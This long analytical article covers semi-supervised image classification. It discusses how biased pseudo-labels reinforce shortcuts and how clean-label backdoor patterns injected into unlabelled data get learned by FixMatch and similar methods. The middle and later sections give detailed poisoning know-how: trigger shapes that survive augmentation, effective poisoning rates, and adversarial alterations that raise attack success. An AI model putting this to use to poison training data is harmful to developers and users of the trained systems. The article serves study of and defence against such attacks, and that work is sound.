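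With a biased teacher, more images that contradict the cue can make the student worse. The fixed labels can explain the apparent conflict with Chen's theorem. The teacher makes its cue-driven mistakes on these images, so a balanced set, which contains many of them, has many wrong labels that are never revised. In a set with few such images, most labels are right, and a student with good pretrained features can learn the content from the correctly labelled images and apply it to the rest.

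Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on four real image datasets, with cues such as the background when classifying birds or gender when classifying the age of faces. They paired five pretrained vision models as teachers and students and trained only the final layer. With teachers trained on balanced labels, students improved as the unlabelled data became more balanced. With teachers trained on the original skewed labels, students beat their teachers on average on all four datasets when the unlabelled data had the same skew, but this advantage shrank as that data became more balanced. Since the teachers stayed the same, the students were becoming less accurate.

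They also tried a remedy, retraining each student after the first round on only the images it was most confident about, with a loss that puts less pressure on the student to match labels it finds improbable. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher was biased and the unlabelled data balanced, the confident subset contained a smaller share of minority images, which partly explains why the remedy helped.

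That finding matters for methods with a confidence threshold, such as FixMatch. If FixMatch starts with a biased classifier, its threshold may also exclude many of the images that contradict the cue. This would protect the classifier from wrong labels, but it would also delay or prevent training on the images that could correct it. Liu and colleagues did not test FixMatch, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

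### What happens without contradicting examples

Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) make the most direct comparison in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*. They also classified CelebA portraits by gender, starting with labelled images of 500 blond women and 500 non-blond men. One unlabelled set contained 1,000 images of each combination of gender and hair colour. The other repeated the skew of the labelled data, with only blond women and non-blond men, 2,000 of each. Hair colour points to the wrong gender for about half the people in the test set, so a classifier that used only hair colour would score 50%.

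They trained a standard network, a BagNet and an edge-based network. The BagNet uses only small patches of the image, so it depends on local colour and texture. The edge-based network receives an outline drawing made from the photograph by an edge-detection program, which hides most of the hair colour. Self-training began with the most confident pseudo-labels and added another 5% of the unlabelled images in each of 20 rounds, relabelling them every time.

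They also co-trained the BagNet and the outline network. In co-training, each network adds its most confident pseudo-labels to a common pool, and both train on that pool. The table gives test accuracy.

| Network and method | Labelled only | Balanced unlabelled set | Skewed unlabelled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, self-training | 67.1% | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| BagNet, self-training | 69.4% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
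| Outlines, self-training | 80.9% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| BagNet, co-trained with outlines | 69.4% | 91.4% | 76.5% |
| Outlines, co-trained with BagNet | 80.9% | 89.6% | 82.2% |

The outline network gained almost five points from the balanced set and nothing from the skewed one. Its starting accuracy and gain are close to those in Chen's experiment with hair colour. The balanced set harmed the BagNet. Jain and colleagues explain that a network relying on hair colour will label a blond man "woman", and training on that label suppresses the features that would have identified him correctly. They give the same explanation for the standard network, but their figures show that it gained from both sets. After self-training, a new standard network trained on its pseudo-labels still recognised only 47% of the women who were not blond, compared with 98% of the blond women.

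Co-training on the balanced set mostly removed this gap. A new standard network trained on the pooled pseudo-labels recognised 87% of the women who were not blond, with 92% accuracy overall. The outline network could label these women using something other than hair colour, and its labels then gave the BagNet examples that contradicted the cue.

Skewed unlabelled data can bring a shortcut back. Jain and colleagues trained a new standard network, which sees colour, on the original labels and the outline network's pseudo-labels. With the balanced set, it scored 86.6%, slightly more than the outline network did with that set. With the skewed set, it scored 76.6%, almost four points less than the outline network did. Every woman in the training data was blond, so hair colour predicted most of the labels and the new network could use it again.

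It still scored higher than a standard network trained on the labelled images alone, which reached 67.1%. The outline network's mistakes probably helped. When it labels a blond woman "man", the pseudo-label is wrong but contradicts the cue, as in the last row of the cow table, where errors reduce agreement from 100% to 90%. Jain and colleagues use this to explain why the BagNet improved from 69.4% to 76.5% when co-trained on the skewed set.

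In a second experiment, they left the cue out of the unlabelled data. They gave each class in STL-10 its own colour tint in the labelled images and did not tint the unlabelled or test images. The standard network started at 14% accuracy, barely above chance for ten classes, and self-training raised this only to 18%. The BagNet stayed at about 13%, but reached 55% when co-trained with the outline network. A network doesn't learn to ignore tints from images without them, and the pseudo-labels it gives those images are of little use if it has learned almost nothing but the tints.

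Outside such experiments, developers rarely know how many of their unlabelled images contradict a cue. In *Weed Detection in Challenging Field Conditions*, Saleh, Hatano and Rahimi Azghadi (2025) looked for Guinea grass in photographs of sugarcane fields, using about 975 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled images. Their classifier scored 0.89 on F1, which combines precision and recall. But heat maps of the regions that influenced its predictions often highlighted dark shadows instead of leaves. The researchers attributed this to a learned link between shadows and vegetation, and argued that pseudo-labelling helps to reduce it.

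Saleh and colleagues' measurements don't establish that. With a confidence threshold of 0.99, they added 1,390 pseudo-labelled images and the F1 score rose to 0.90. They then tried models that locate each plant. With pseudo-labels, the better model found 78.2% of weeds, up from 77.1%, though their discussion describes this gain as about three points. Either gain could come from having more training images. They report no separate error rate for images of shadows without weeds, and they don't say how many of those images passed the threshold or what labels the images received.

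The unlabelled set can weaken the shortcut only if it includes images in which the cue and the class appear separately. If shadows and weeds always appear together, a classifier that detects shadows fits the pseudo-labels as well as one that detects leaves. Photographs of shaded ground without weeds, or of weeds in full sun, can separate the two, provided that the classifier labels enough of them by whether they contain weeds. If it labels the shaded ground "weed", those photographs strengthen the shortcut by adding examples that pair shadows with the weed label.

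## Why does a pattern found only in unlabelled images become a sign of a class?

Grass and hair colour appear in the labelled images, so a classifier can learn to use them before it trains on any unlabelled data. But none of the 250 labelled photographs in the opening example contains the grid, so the labelled part of the loss cannot train the model to connect it with cats or anything else. The model has to learn the connection from the 100 gridded cats in the unlabelled set, which it must first recognise as cats.

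Shejwalkar and colleagues explain how this happens in FixMatch. At first the model learns almost entirely from the clean labelled images, so it identifies cats by their appearance. A faint grid doesn't hide the cat, so once the model is reasonably good, it labels the gridded cats "cat" with enough confidence to pass the threshold, and from then on it trains on them with that label. The cats' poses vary, and strong augmentation may distort the fur or mask the head, but the grid looks much the same in all 100 images, so the model comes to treat it as a sign of "cat". The weakly augmented view used to produce the pseudo-label also contains the grid, so the grid then helps to produce the same "cat" label that the model learned to associate with it.

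Every pseudo-label in this sequence can be correct. The model learns the shortcut because it labels the patterned images accurately, whereas in confirmation bias it reinforces its own mistakes.

### How 100 images add up

In the one-step example, the model gave a photograph a probability of 0.97 for "cat" in the weak view and p = 0.60 in the strong view. Suppose that this photograph carries the grid, that one unit in the network outputs 1 when the grid is present and 0 when it is absent, and that a weight connects this unit to the score for "cat". The training step raises the weight in proportion to 1 − p if the pseudo-label is "cat", and lowers it in proportion to p if the pseudo-label is any other class. These two quantities are the sizes of the cross-entropy loss's slope in each case, before the learning rate and batch size scale them.

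The single photograph contributes a push of 0.40. If the model labels all 100 gridded images "cat" and their mean strong-view probability is 0.60, the pushes add up to 100 × 0.40 = 40. If the pseudo-labels are instead spread evenly over the ten classes and the probability is 0.10, the sum is 10 × 0.90 − 90 × 0.10 = 0. Both are cases of one formula,

push = N × (s − p)

where N is the number of patterned images in training, s is the share of them with the pseudo-label "cat" and p is their mean strong-view probability of "cat".

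| Patterned images labelled "cat" | Mean strong-view probability of "cat" | Summed push |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0.60 | 40 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.60 | 20 |
| 10 of 100 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.95 | 5 |

The 100 gridded cats are 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 2% of the cat class. Neither percentage appears in the formula, because the other 4,900 cats and the 45,000 images of other classes have no grid, so they give the unit an output of 0 and don't change the grid's weight. Cats raise the weight of an ordinary feature such as pointed ears, but dogs that share the feature lower it. Only a gridded image with a different pseudo-label could lower the grid's weight, and if the model labels the gridded cats correctly, the training set contains none.

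The model also trains on each of the 100 images about 1,800 times during the main runs by Shejwalkar and colleagues, which last 200,000 steps. FixMatch's batches hold 448 unlabelled images, so each batch contains slightly less than one of the 100 on average.

The push fades as p approaches 1, so the weight might stop growing before it is large enough to override the content of a ship image. How large it gets depends on how badly strong augmentation damages the cat images. Suppose one cat image is so damaged that, without the grid, the model would give "cat" a probability of 0.05. To raise this to 0.95, the grid has to multiply the odds of "cat" (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) by 361, which requires a weight of about 5.9. If the grid then appears on a ship image to which the model would otherwise give a 0.01 probability of "cat", the same weight raises that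 probability to 0.78. Training on badly damaged cat images can therefore make the model follow the grid even when the rest of the image points to another class.

A real network starts without a grid unit and has to learn one. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model adds one term to a linear classifier, the square of the input's component along a single direction. The setting is supervised, with two classes, and some training examples carry a pattern and a false label. If the direction does not overlap with the pattern at all, training gives the squared term a weight of exactly zero. Otherwise, when only a small share of examples carry the pattern, the weight grows in proportion to the overlap.

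When the direction was also trained by gradient descent, it reached 60% to 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the pattern, so training built most of a detector for it. False labels make this easier because only the pattern can explain them. The image content can also explain correct pseudo-labels, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the gridded cats.

### What happened during training

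Shejwalkar and colleagues (ICCV, October 2023) followed the patterned images through training on CIFAR-10 with "horse" as the target class. For FixMatch, they plotted the average class number of the pseudo-labels, on a scale from 0 to 9 where "horse" is 7. The average moved towards 7, and the attack success rate rose some time later. An average class number is a poor measure, since equal numbers of frogs (class 6) and ships (class 8) would also give 7. Their plot for ReMixMatch instead shows the model's average confidence in "horse". This was low at first, which they think may be due to distribution alignment, and became very high once the model had learned what horses look like. The model learned to associate the pattern with the class only after that.

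Connor and Emanuele found a more abrupt change in a run with 250 CIFAR-10 labels and 500 patterned images. The attack success rate stayed low, then jumped as the model came to assign nearly all the patterned images to the target class with high confidence. These images also carried perturbations, so the timing may differ for images with only a pattern.

The confidence threshold could produce such a jump. Suppose half the gridded cat images have passed 0.95, while another has a probability of 0.80 in the weak view and contributes nothing. If training on the first half gives the grid a weight of 2, the excluded image's probability rises to 0.97. It then enters training as a cat and adds a push to the weight, which helps more images pass the threshold. A few confident wrong labels would slow this considerably. In the table, the push falls from 40 to 20 if a fifth of the patterned images have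 another pseudo-label.

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a defence against injected patterns, compares two models trained on CIFAR-10 with the same 100 patterned images. One started from random parameters and the other from parameters trained on clean ImageNet photographs. The pretrained model had a markedly lower attack success rate, especially in the first 100,000 steps. The paper plots these rates but doesn't give the numbers.

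If correct pseudo-labels were all that mattered, pretraining should have helped the model learn the pattern. A model that already has good visual features can recognise the patterned cats earlier, so it trains for longer on the pattern with the target label. But good features also help it to recognise a cat in the strong view, which reduces the push. When the strong-view probability is 0.95 instead of 0.60, the sum falls from 40 to 5. This would fit both the result and Wang's interpretation that the pattern and the natural features compete early in training. The difference was clearest in the first 100,000 steps, so pretraining may delay the learning of the pattern more than it prevents it.

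Accounts differ somewhat on how early this happens. Wang and colleagues credit Shejwalkar and colleagues with observing that attack success tends to rise sharply within the first 5,000 steps. Shejwalkar's paper doesn't give that number and stresses that the pattern comes after the correct pseudo-labels. Both accounts could be right, because 5,000 steps are only 2.5% of a 200,000-step run, and a model can learn to recognise many horses before then.

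### When the pseudo-labels go wrong

The curves show that attack success rises after the pseudo-labels improve, but not that the pseudo-labels cause the rise, since both could simply improve with training. Attack success usually falls in settings where fewer patterned images receive the target label, which is better evidence of a causal link.

The clearest case comes from patterned images that don't belong to the target class. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested an earlier method, DeHiB, which alters images from other classes in a way meant to make the model label them as the target. Augmentation destroyed the alterations, so the images did not get the intended pseudo-labels, and attack success with FixMatch was 0.9%. They report that fixed patterns on images from other classes failed completely for the same reason. In these cases, the share s in the formula is no higher for the target class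 than for others. Connor and Emanuele also found that a model comes to ignore a pattern when the pseudo-labels of the patterned images are spread over many classes.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then kept the clean-label set-up and changed the target class. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, attack success was lower for birds and cats, for which accuracy on ordinary test images was only 72% and 65%. A model that often mislabels birds will also mislabel many birds that carry the pattern.

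When the number of patterned images was varied from 0.1% to 0.5% of the training set, success was lower at both ends of the range than in the middle. With very few patterned images, almost all got the target label, but there were too few to teach the model the association. With many, some got arbitrary labels. The paper doesn't explain why adding more images of the same kind should make their labels worse, and the reason isn't obvious. Connor and Emanuele used 500 images, which is 1% of CIFAR-10, and still measured an average success rate of 73.7% with images that carried a pattern but no perturbation. The drop in success at higher numbers may therefore depend on the particular pattern or training set-up.

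Good pseudo-labels aren't enough either. FixMatch recognised frogs and ships well, but attack success was only about 65% when either was the target class. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't need the pattern because these classes are so easy to recognise. Connor and Emanuele likewise report that models rely less on the pattern when the content is clear. This fits the last row of the table, where all the labels are right but the content already predicts them so well that the pattern adds little.

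If that is correct, the pattern should become the strongest sign of a class when the model recognises the content easily in the weak view but with difficulty in the strong one. No experiment here measured the model's class probabilities in both views of the patterned images and compared them with attack success. Wang and colleagues also found that attack success differed greatly between target classes for two kinds of pattern, and they consider the reasons unclear.

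### Does strong augmentation help the pattern?

The calculation with the badly damaged cat image suggests that strong augmentation makes the model rely more on the grid by hiding the image's content. Similarly, in the theory by Li and colleagues, hiding a car's wheels makes the model learn about its headlights.

There is good evidence that a pattern is unlikely to become associated with the label if strong augmentation usually hides it. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested one such pattern in ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10, and adding strong augmentation reduced its success rate from 83.4% to zero.

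It is more doubtful that strong augmentation actively helps a pattern that survives it. In the same supervised test, strong augmentation reduced the success rate of the paper's own grid from 99.8% to 88.9%, and from 96.8% to 80.2% on CIFAR-100. Strong augmentation damages both the grid and the image content, and the damage to the grid may have had the larger effect. The success rates without strong augmentation were also already too high to rise much.

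MixMatch is another reason for doubt. It uses no strongly augmented view, yet its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 96.8%, compared with 88.1% for FixMatch. The comparison is unfair because the MixMatch run had 4,000 labels instead of 100 and a more visible grid, but the MixMatch result does show that a model can learn the pattern without heavy distortion of the content. A better test would train FixMatch on the same patterned images with several strengths of strong augmentation, and Shejwalkar and colleagues did not report one.

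Comparisons between semi-supervised and supervised training don't settle the question. Connor and Emanuele's average was 73.7% for semi-supervised training and 32.9% for supervised training, though results varied by class. We would expect this gap if a model learns the content so well from thousands of reliable labels that the pattern adds little. But Shejwalkar's grid pattern showed no consistent gap. With strong augmentation, its success rate in supervised training was about the same as in FixMatch on CIFAR-10 (88.9% against 88.1%) and lower on CIFAR-100 (80.2% against 91.8%). The two groups used different patterns, and a strong enough pattern may succeed under either kind of training.

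### Is the pattern simply easier to learn?

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the final step to the fact that connecting a fixed grid with "cat" is much easier for the model than learning the varied appearance of cats. Neural networks tend to rely on simple features, which is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) examined an extreme form of it, using data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the simplest feature alone, and changing the more complex ones did not affect their predictions.

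That result doesn't apply to the gridded cats, because the grid marks only 100 of the 5,000 cats in the training set and a model that relied on it alone would miss the other 98%. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) studied a closer case, in which simple features appear only in certain subgroups of the training data. The networks used each simple feature to classify the subgroup that had it, and also kept using complex features. The paper compares this to a decision tree with several levels. In the cat example, the tree would first check for the grid, then classify images without one by their content.

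The claim that the model learned the grid quickly because the grid is simple also needs a definition of "simple" that doesn't depend on learning speed. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) assumes that simple features are, by definition, the ones a network learns quickly. This is a workable starting point for suppressing them, but it makes the claim about the grid circular. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that a feature has no general, rigorous definition. Earlier demonstrations therefore used partly artificial data, such as coloured digits, whose features are easier to tell apart. The paper's own definition and proofs are for networks with one hidden layer, which are far smaller than the networks in the FixMatch experiments.

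*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on learning speed. It treats learning as a search for the shortest total description, made up of the rule plus the information still needed to recover the labels once the rule is known. With more data, a complex rule can make this total shorter, because the rule is described only once but slightly reduces the information needed for every example. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks followed the same progression from simple to complex features as a compressor that makes this total as short as possible.

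They did not study injected patterns, but their trade-off is useful for thinking about the grid. If the content of an image gives the right label a probability of 0.60, describing that label takes about 0.74 bits, so the labels of 100 gridded cats take about 74 bits. A compressor should add the rule "grid means cat" if it can describe the rule in fewer than 74 bits. If the content already gives each cat a probability of 0.99, all 100 labels take less than 2 bits, and the rule is unlikely to save more bits than it takes to describe. The result therefore depends on how much the content leaves unexplained as well as on how simple the pattern is. Adding more ordinary cats and ships wouldn't rule out the grid, because the rule doesn't apply to images without one.

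Models usually learn to associate an injected pattern with a class faster than they learn clean examples, but the association can form without this speed. The measurements come mostly from supervised training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared nine kinds of attack and found that the loss on patterned examples always fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. For six of the nine, it was close to zero after two passes through the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same in most cases, with a greater effect when there were more patterned examples or the pattern was stronger. But with BadNets, a well-known attack, the loss on patterned examples fell more slowly than on clean ones, and the model still learned the pattern well.

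In semi-supervised training, Shejwalkar and colleagues found almost the same loss on patterned and clean unlabelled images, which they attribute to strong augmentation. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the pattern is easier to learn. If an image of a cat with a grid over it has a correct pseudo-label, its loss can be low because of its content alone. The pseudo-label also comes from the model being assessed. In supervised training with false labels, by contrast, a model that has learned only the content gets the patterned images wrong, so a fall in their loss shows that it has learned the pattern or memorised the images.

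The order of learning is a better argument that simplicity isn't the whole explanation. The model learns the complex content before the simple grid because the grid has no labels at the start. Simplicity can explain why the model uses the grid once it has labels for it. Even then, *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that the share of patterned examples, the size of the pattern and the complexity of the model all affected whether a model learned the association. Some settings gave high accuracy on clean images with little susceptibility to the pattern.

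### The model still knows what a cat looks like

Shejwalkar and colleagues write that correct pseudo-labels make the model shift from learning the difficult features of the target class to learning the pattern. The model still used the content of the images, because its accuracy on ordinary images of the target class did not collapse. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, that accuracy was 97.5% without patterned images and 97.6% with them. The largest loss in any of their experiments with the grid was three percentage points, for FlexMatch on STL-10. They think the pattern raised the model's confidence in the target class in that experiment, so FlexMatch trained on fewer images of that class.

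The model still learns to recognise the content of images because it trains throughout on the 4,900 cats without a grid, which it can classify only by what they show. The pattern's weight has no effect on these images, so it can become large without making the model worse at recognising an ordinary cat or ship. Seddik and Seddik proved a version of this for their solvable model. When the share of patterned examples is small, any effect on clean accuracy is proportional to the square of that share, so a tenth as many patterned examples have about a hundredth of the effect.

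In some experiments clean accuracy even rose, as with FixMatch on CIFAR-10, where it went from 91.1% to 93.5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that the pattern gave the model an extra signal that helped it learn the target class, but the figures don't support this. The target class makes up a tenth of the test images, so its gain of 0.1 points accounts for only 0.01 of the 2.4 points. The rest came from the other nine classes, where the patterned images offer no obvious help, and may just be variation between training runs.

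## Which patterns are learned, and how strongly?

The same pattern can have a much stronger effect in one laboratory than in another. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their grid pattern with five algorithms on four image collections, but left out UDA and FlexMatch on CIFAR-100 because those runs would have taken too long. In the remaining 18 combinations, the attack success rate ranged from 49.8% to 97.1%. Lee, Kao and colleagues repeated all 18 combinations to test a defence in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024). Without the defence, their success rates were often much higher.

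In each cell of the table, the first figure comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues and the second from Lee and colleagues.

| Images | MixMatch | ReMixMatch | UDA | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.8% / 98.1% | 84.3% / 83.7% | 81.5% / 98.1% | 88.1% / 97.5% | 87.9% / 97.2% |
| SVHN | 83.7% / 88.7% | 51.1% / 50.0% | 95.5% / 97.3% | 97.1% / 98.8% | 50.1% / 98.8% |
| STL-10 | 86.2% / 79.9% | 82.2% / 74.9% | 57.1% / 96.3% | 92.4% / 99.6% | 49.8% / 99.8% |
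| CIFAR-100 | 92.8% / 93.2% | 97.1% / 94.8% | – | 91.8% / 99.2% | – |

Shejwalkar and colleagues write in their results section that success exceeded 80% "in all the cases", but four of their 18 figures are lower. They correctly mention these exceptions in their introduction, two each for SVHN and STL-10. The incorrect sentence appears in both the 2022 preprint and the 2023 conference paper, and the preprint's abstract also counts twenty combinations instead of 18.

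Three of the four low rates disappeared in the re-run. FlexMatch on STL-10 rose from 49.8% to 99.8%, and only ReMixMatch on SVHN stayed at about 50%. The average over all 18 combinations rose from 81% to 91%. Both groups trained for 200,000 steps and put the grid on 0.2% of the training images, except in the original run of UDA on CIFAR-10, which used 0.1%. But the original runs used the TorchSSL code package, while Lee and colleagues took their settings from another package, USB.

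Better training may explain part of the difference. FlexMatch's clean accuracy on SVHN was 83.9% in the original run and 93.9% in the re-run, and a more accurate model gives more of the patterned images the right pseudo-label. But on STL-10, the two FlexMatch accuracies were less than three points apart, and on SVHN, ReMixMatch became almost five points more accurate without any rise in attack success. Finding the cause would require changing one setting at a time.

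Some of the differences may be due to chance. The original figures are medians of five runs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, medians of three for STL-10, and a single run for CIFAR-100. The re-run figures are means of three runs. Lee and colleagues also report that the success rate for MixMatch on STL-10 was 79.9% before two attempted repairs and about 94% after them. Repair should not strengthen the association, so separately trained models may well differ by ten points or more.

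In the re-run, all ten success rates for FixMatch, FlexMatch and UDA are above 96%, while those for MixMatch and ReMixMatch range from 50% to 98%. MixMatch and ReMixMatch blend images with one another, and Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that this weakens the pattern. A blend of 70% gridded cat and 30% ship, for example, contains the grid at only 70% of its strength. The original experiments don't show the same gap. Success exceeded 80% in seven of the eight combinations with MixMatch or ReMixMatch and in seven of the ten with the other algorithms. But the grid was more visible in the MixMatch and ReMixMatch runs, which may have made up for the blending. Even in the re-run, MixMatch did as well as any other algorithm on CIFAR-10, so blending can't be the whole explanation.

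Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained models on several kinds of patterned images, again to test a defence. Researchers testing a defence have a reason to choose settings where the undefended model learns the pattern well. Their re-runs are good evidence that the effect is real, but weaker evidence of how often it would occur under settings chosen for other reasons.

### Why earlier patterns failed

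Several patterns that work well in supervised training have almost no effect in semi-supervised training. The earlier formula for the push towards the target class, N × (s − p), helps to explain why. It assumed that the pattern is visible in every strong view. If it is visible in only a share v of them, the push becomes roughly

push = N × v × (s − p)

because training on a view without the pattern doesn't change the pattern's weight. As before, N counts the patterned images, s is the share labelled as the target class, and p is their mean strong-view probability of that class. A pattern can therefore fail because augmentation hides it or because the images don't get the right pseudo-labels.

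DeHiB fails because of its pseudo-labels. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tested it without access to the victim's labelled images, its success rate was about 1% with all five algorithms. With access, the rate was between 11% and 36%. Feng and Li (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, point to another reason DeHiB looked stronger in its original tests. Its designers assumed that the developer first trains a model on the labelled images and then fine-tunes it on the unlabelled ones, whereas FixMatch and similar algorithms train on both from the start.

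Two other patterns, both added to images of the target class, show the difference between losing the pattern and losing the label. One is a set of small squares. The other, called Narcissus, is a faint computed change to the whole image that makes a trained model more confident in the target class. The table compares the success rates that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured for these patterns and the grid on CIFAR-10. The share of patterned images was 5% in the supervised runs with squares and 0.2% in all other runs.

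| Pattern | Supervised | Supervised, strong augmentation | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small squares | 83.4% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Narcissus | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Grid | 99.8% | 88.9% | 88.1% |

Strong augmentation made the squares ineffective even when the labels were fixed. Narcissus still worked, but only with fixed labels. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, in *Supplementary material for The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, explain that even weak augmentation disrupts the computed change, so the model gives the images other pseudo-labels. They also attribute the failure to strong augmentation covering parts of the Narcissus pattern, but the 99.5% result makes that unlikely to matter much. Adding the grid to the Narcissus images failed too, because they still didn't get the right pseudo-labels.

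In a series of images where a pattern gradually faded in, every image got the target class as its pseudo-label, but attack success was still low. The researchers suspect the pattern was too faint in many of the images to contribute much.

Masking alone probably doesn't explain why small squares fail. If the mask is a randomly placed square covering a quarter of the image, it completely hides a small patch in at most about a quarter of the strong views. The share v would still be about 0.75, and the push would fall by only about a quarter. The other distortions presumably matter too, since they can move, stretch or recolour a small patch until it no longer looks like the same feature.

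Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that a pattern has to cover the whole image, but Connor and Emanuele found exceptions. They used FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with moderately altered images of the target class. A small patch in one corner had a success rate of 1.4%, but a larger patch in the same corner reached 94.5%, and marks in all four corners reached 90.0%. These runs had 500 patterned images instead of 100, which may have made up for the pattern's smaller area. Enough of each successful pattern survives the strong augmentation, and repeating a pattern over the whole image is one way to ensure this. Lee and colleagues tested another repeating pattern, which they describe as invisible, and measured a success rate of 91.2% on CIFAR-10.

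### Too few and too many patterned images

Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the share of patterned images between 0.1% and 0.5% and found success rates above 60% for shares between 0.2% and 0.4%. In Connor and Emanuele's experiments, the attack failed at shares below 0.6%, including those that had worked for Shejwalkar and colleagues. Above 0.6%, success rose and then levelled off, with no decline up to 5%, which is 2,500 images or half the training images of one class.

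Small numbers of patterned images have a weak effect because 50 of them influence training only half as much as 100 do. A pattern that covers less of the image probably needs more examples, which could explain why the corner marks required more images than the grid did.

Shejwalkar and colleagues report that larger amounts scatter the pseudo-labels, but it is harder to see why they would. In the earlier example, 100 correctly labelled images with a strong-view probability of 0.60 gave a push of 40. By the same formula, 250 images with that probability give a push below 40 only if fewer than 76% of them get the target label. About a quarter of the images would therefore have to get other labels, even though they show the same kind of content as before.

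The decline may occur because a larger set of patterned images begins to affect the model earlier. If the first confident pseudo-labels for these images include several mistakes, the model may start to associate the pattern with the wrong classes before it recognises the target class reliably. More patterned images would strengthen this early feedback. Shejwalkar and colleagues also shortened the FixMatch runs in these tests from 200,000 steps to 50,000 to save time, which left the model less time to correct such mistakes. Connor and Emanuele trained for 100,000 steps with 250 labels. The decline may therefore result from short training, but nobody has repeated the test with longer runs.

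The variety of the patterned images seems to matter less than their number. Shejwalkar and colleagues used several copies of fewer images, keeping the total at 0.2%. On CIFAR-10, success rose from 81.5% to 84.3% with UDA and from 87.9% to 89.1% with FlexMatch. Both increases are too small to distinguish from chance, but success should have fallen if variety were essential.

Adding clean labels doesn't reliably weaken the attack. When Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the labelled set between 50 and 500 images, attack success stayed above 70% in almost all cases. As the number of labels grew, success fell and then rose on CIFAR-10, but rose and then fell on SVHN, and the reason is unknown. Connor and Emanuele tried 250, 4,000 and 40,000 clean labels in a collection of 50,000 training images, and the model learned the pattern from the other images every time. Attack success was lowest with 4,000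 labels, but they ran each setting only once.

### Why some classes are more affected

In the FixMatch runs by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the pattern had a weaker effect for birds and cats, which the model classified poorly, and for frogs and ships, which it classified well. In the formula, s is low for birds and cats, and p is probably high for frogs and ships, so s − p is small for all four classes.

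Other results mostly fit this account. Cats and dogs with ReMixMatch, and the digits 3 and 5 in SVHN with FixMatch, were also poorly recognised and had low success. In Connor and Emanuele's experiments, success was low for airplanes, automobiles and ships when the images were only slightly altered. For automobiles and ships, this may be because they are easy to recognise.

Both groups found a weak effect for ships, but they disagree about other classes, perhaps partly because of the short training runs. Shejwalkar and colleagues trained their models for 50,000 steps and got accuracies of 72% for birds and 65% for cats, which would probably rise with more training. If so, bird images with the pattern would get better pseudo-labels and might become as effective as images from other classes.

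Success rates also differ between classes, which limits what a single rate can tell us. Connor and Emanuele report an average success rate of 73.7% over five runs, each with a different target class (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats or deer). The rate was very high in some runs and low in others, so someone who tested only one class could have concluded that the pattern almost always works or that it seldom does.

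### Altering the images as well as adding a pattern

In supervised training, a clean-label pattern works better when the rest of the image is hard to recognise, because the label is fixed and the model has to rely more on the pattern to predict it. In semi-supervised training, the same difficulty can prevent the image from receiving its label. Connor and Emanuele studied this trade-off using FixMatch with 250 labels and 500 patterned images, or 1% of CIFAR-10. They altered the target-class images with small computed changes that tend to cause misclassification, then added the pattern.

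| Alteration of the patterned images | FixMatch | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 32.9% |
| Moderate | 93.6% | 82.6% |
| Strong | Very low | Higher than with moderate alteration |

With strong alteration, the FixMatch model confidently assigned most of the images to classes other than the target. The alterations were not designed to produce any particular class, so the wrong labels spread over many classes. The supervised model's labels were fixed, and attack success against it continued to rise.

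The formula gives the same rise and fall, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that all 500 unaltered images get the target label, but the model already gives that class a probability of 0.95 in the strong view. The push is 500 × (1 − 0.95) = 25. With moderate alteration, 85% of the images keep the label and the probability falls to 0.50, so the push is 500 × (0.85 − 0.50) = 175. With strong alteration, the share of images with the label and the probability both fall to 0.15, so the push is zero. Increasing the alteration can therefore strengthen the shortcut at first and then prevent it.

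Connor and Emanuele obtained nearly the same results by blending each target-class image with an image from another class. Light blending worked for some classes but not for automobiles or ships, moderate blending worked for all the classes they tried, and heavy blending failed. When blends and computed changes left a similar share of images recognisable, their success rates were also similar. This suggests that recognisability explains the effect, rather than some peculiarity of the computed changes.

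Another experiment separated the two influences by mixing unaltered and strongly altered images in one set, with automobiles as the target class. Unaltered images alone produced a weak association between the pattern and the class. Replacing a few of them with strongly altered images made it much stronger, but a set of only strongly altered images failed. The model apparently first learned to connect the pattern with the class from the clear, unaltered images, then used the pattern to label the unclear, altered ones. Too many altered images prevented that first connection from forming.

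Other researchers have had much less success with this kind of attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.1% with altered target-class images in FixMatch on CIFAR-10, and Feng and Li measured 23.5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues used 100 patterned images, which may explain their result, since Connor and Emanuele's attack failed with fewer than 300. Feng and Li used 500, the same number as Connor and Emanuele, but their experiment differed in other ways, with 4,000 labels, a different network and ships as the target class.

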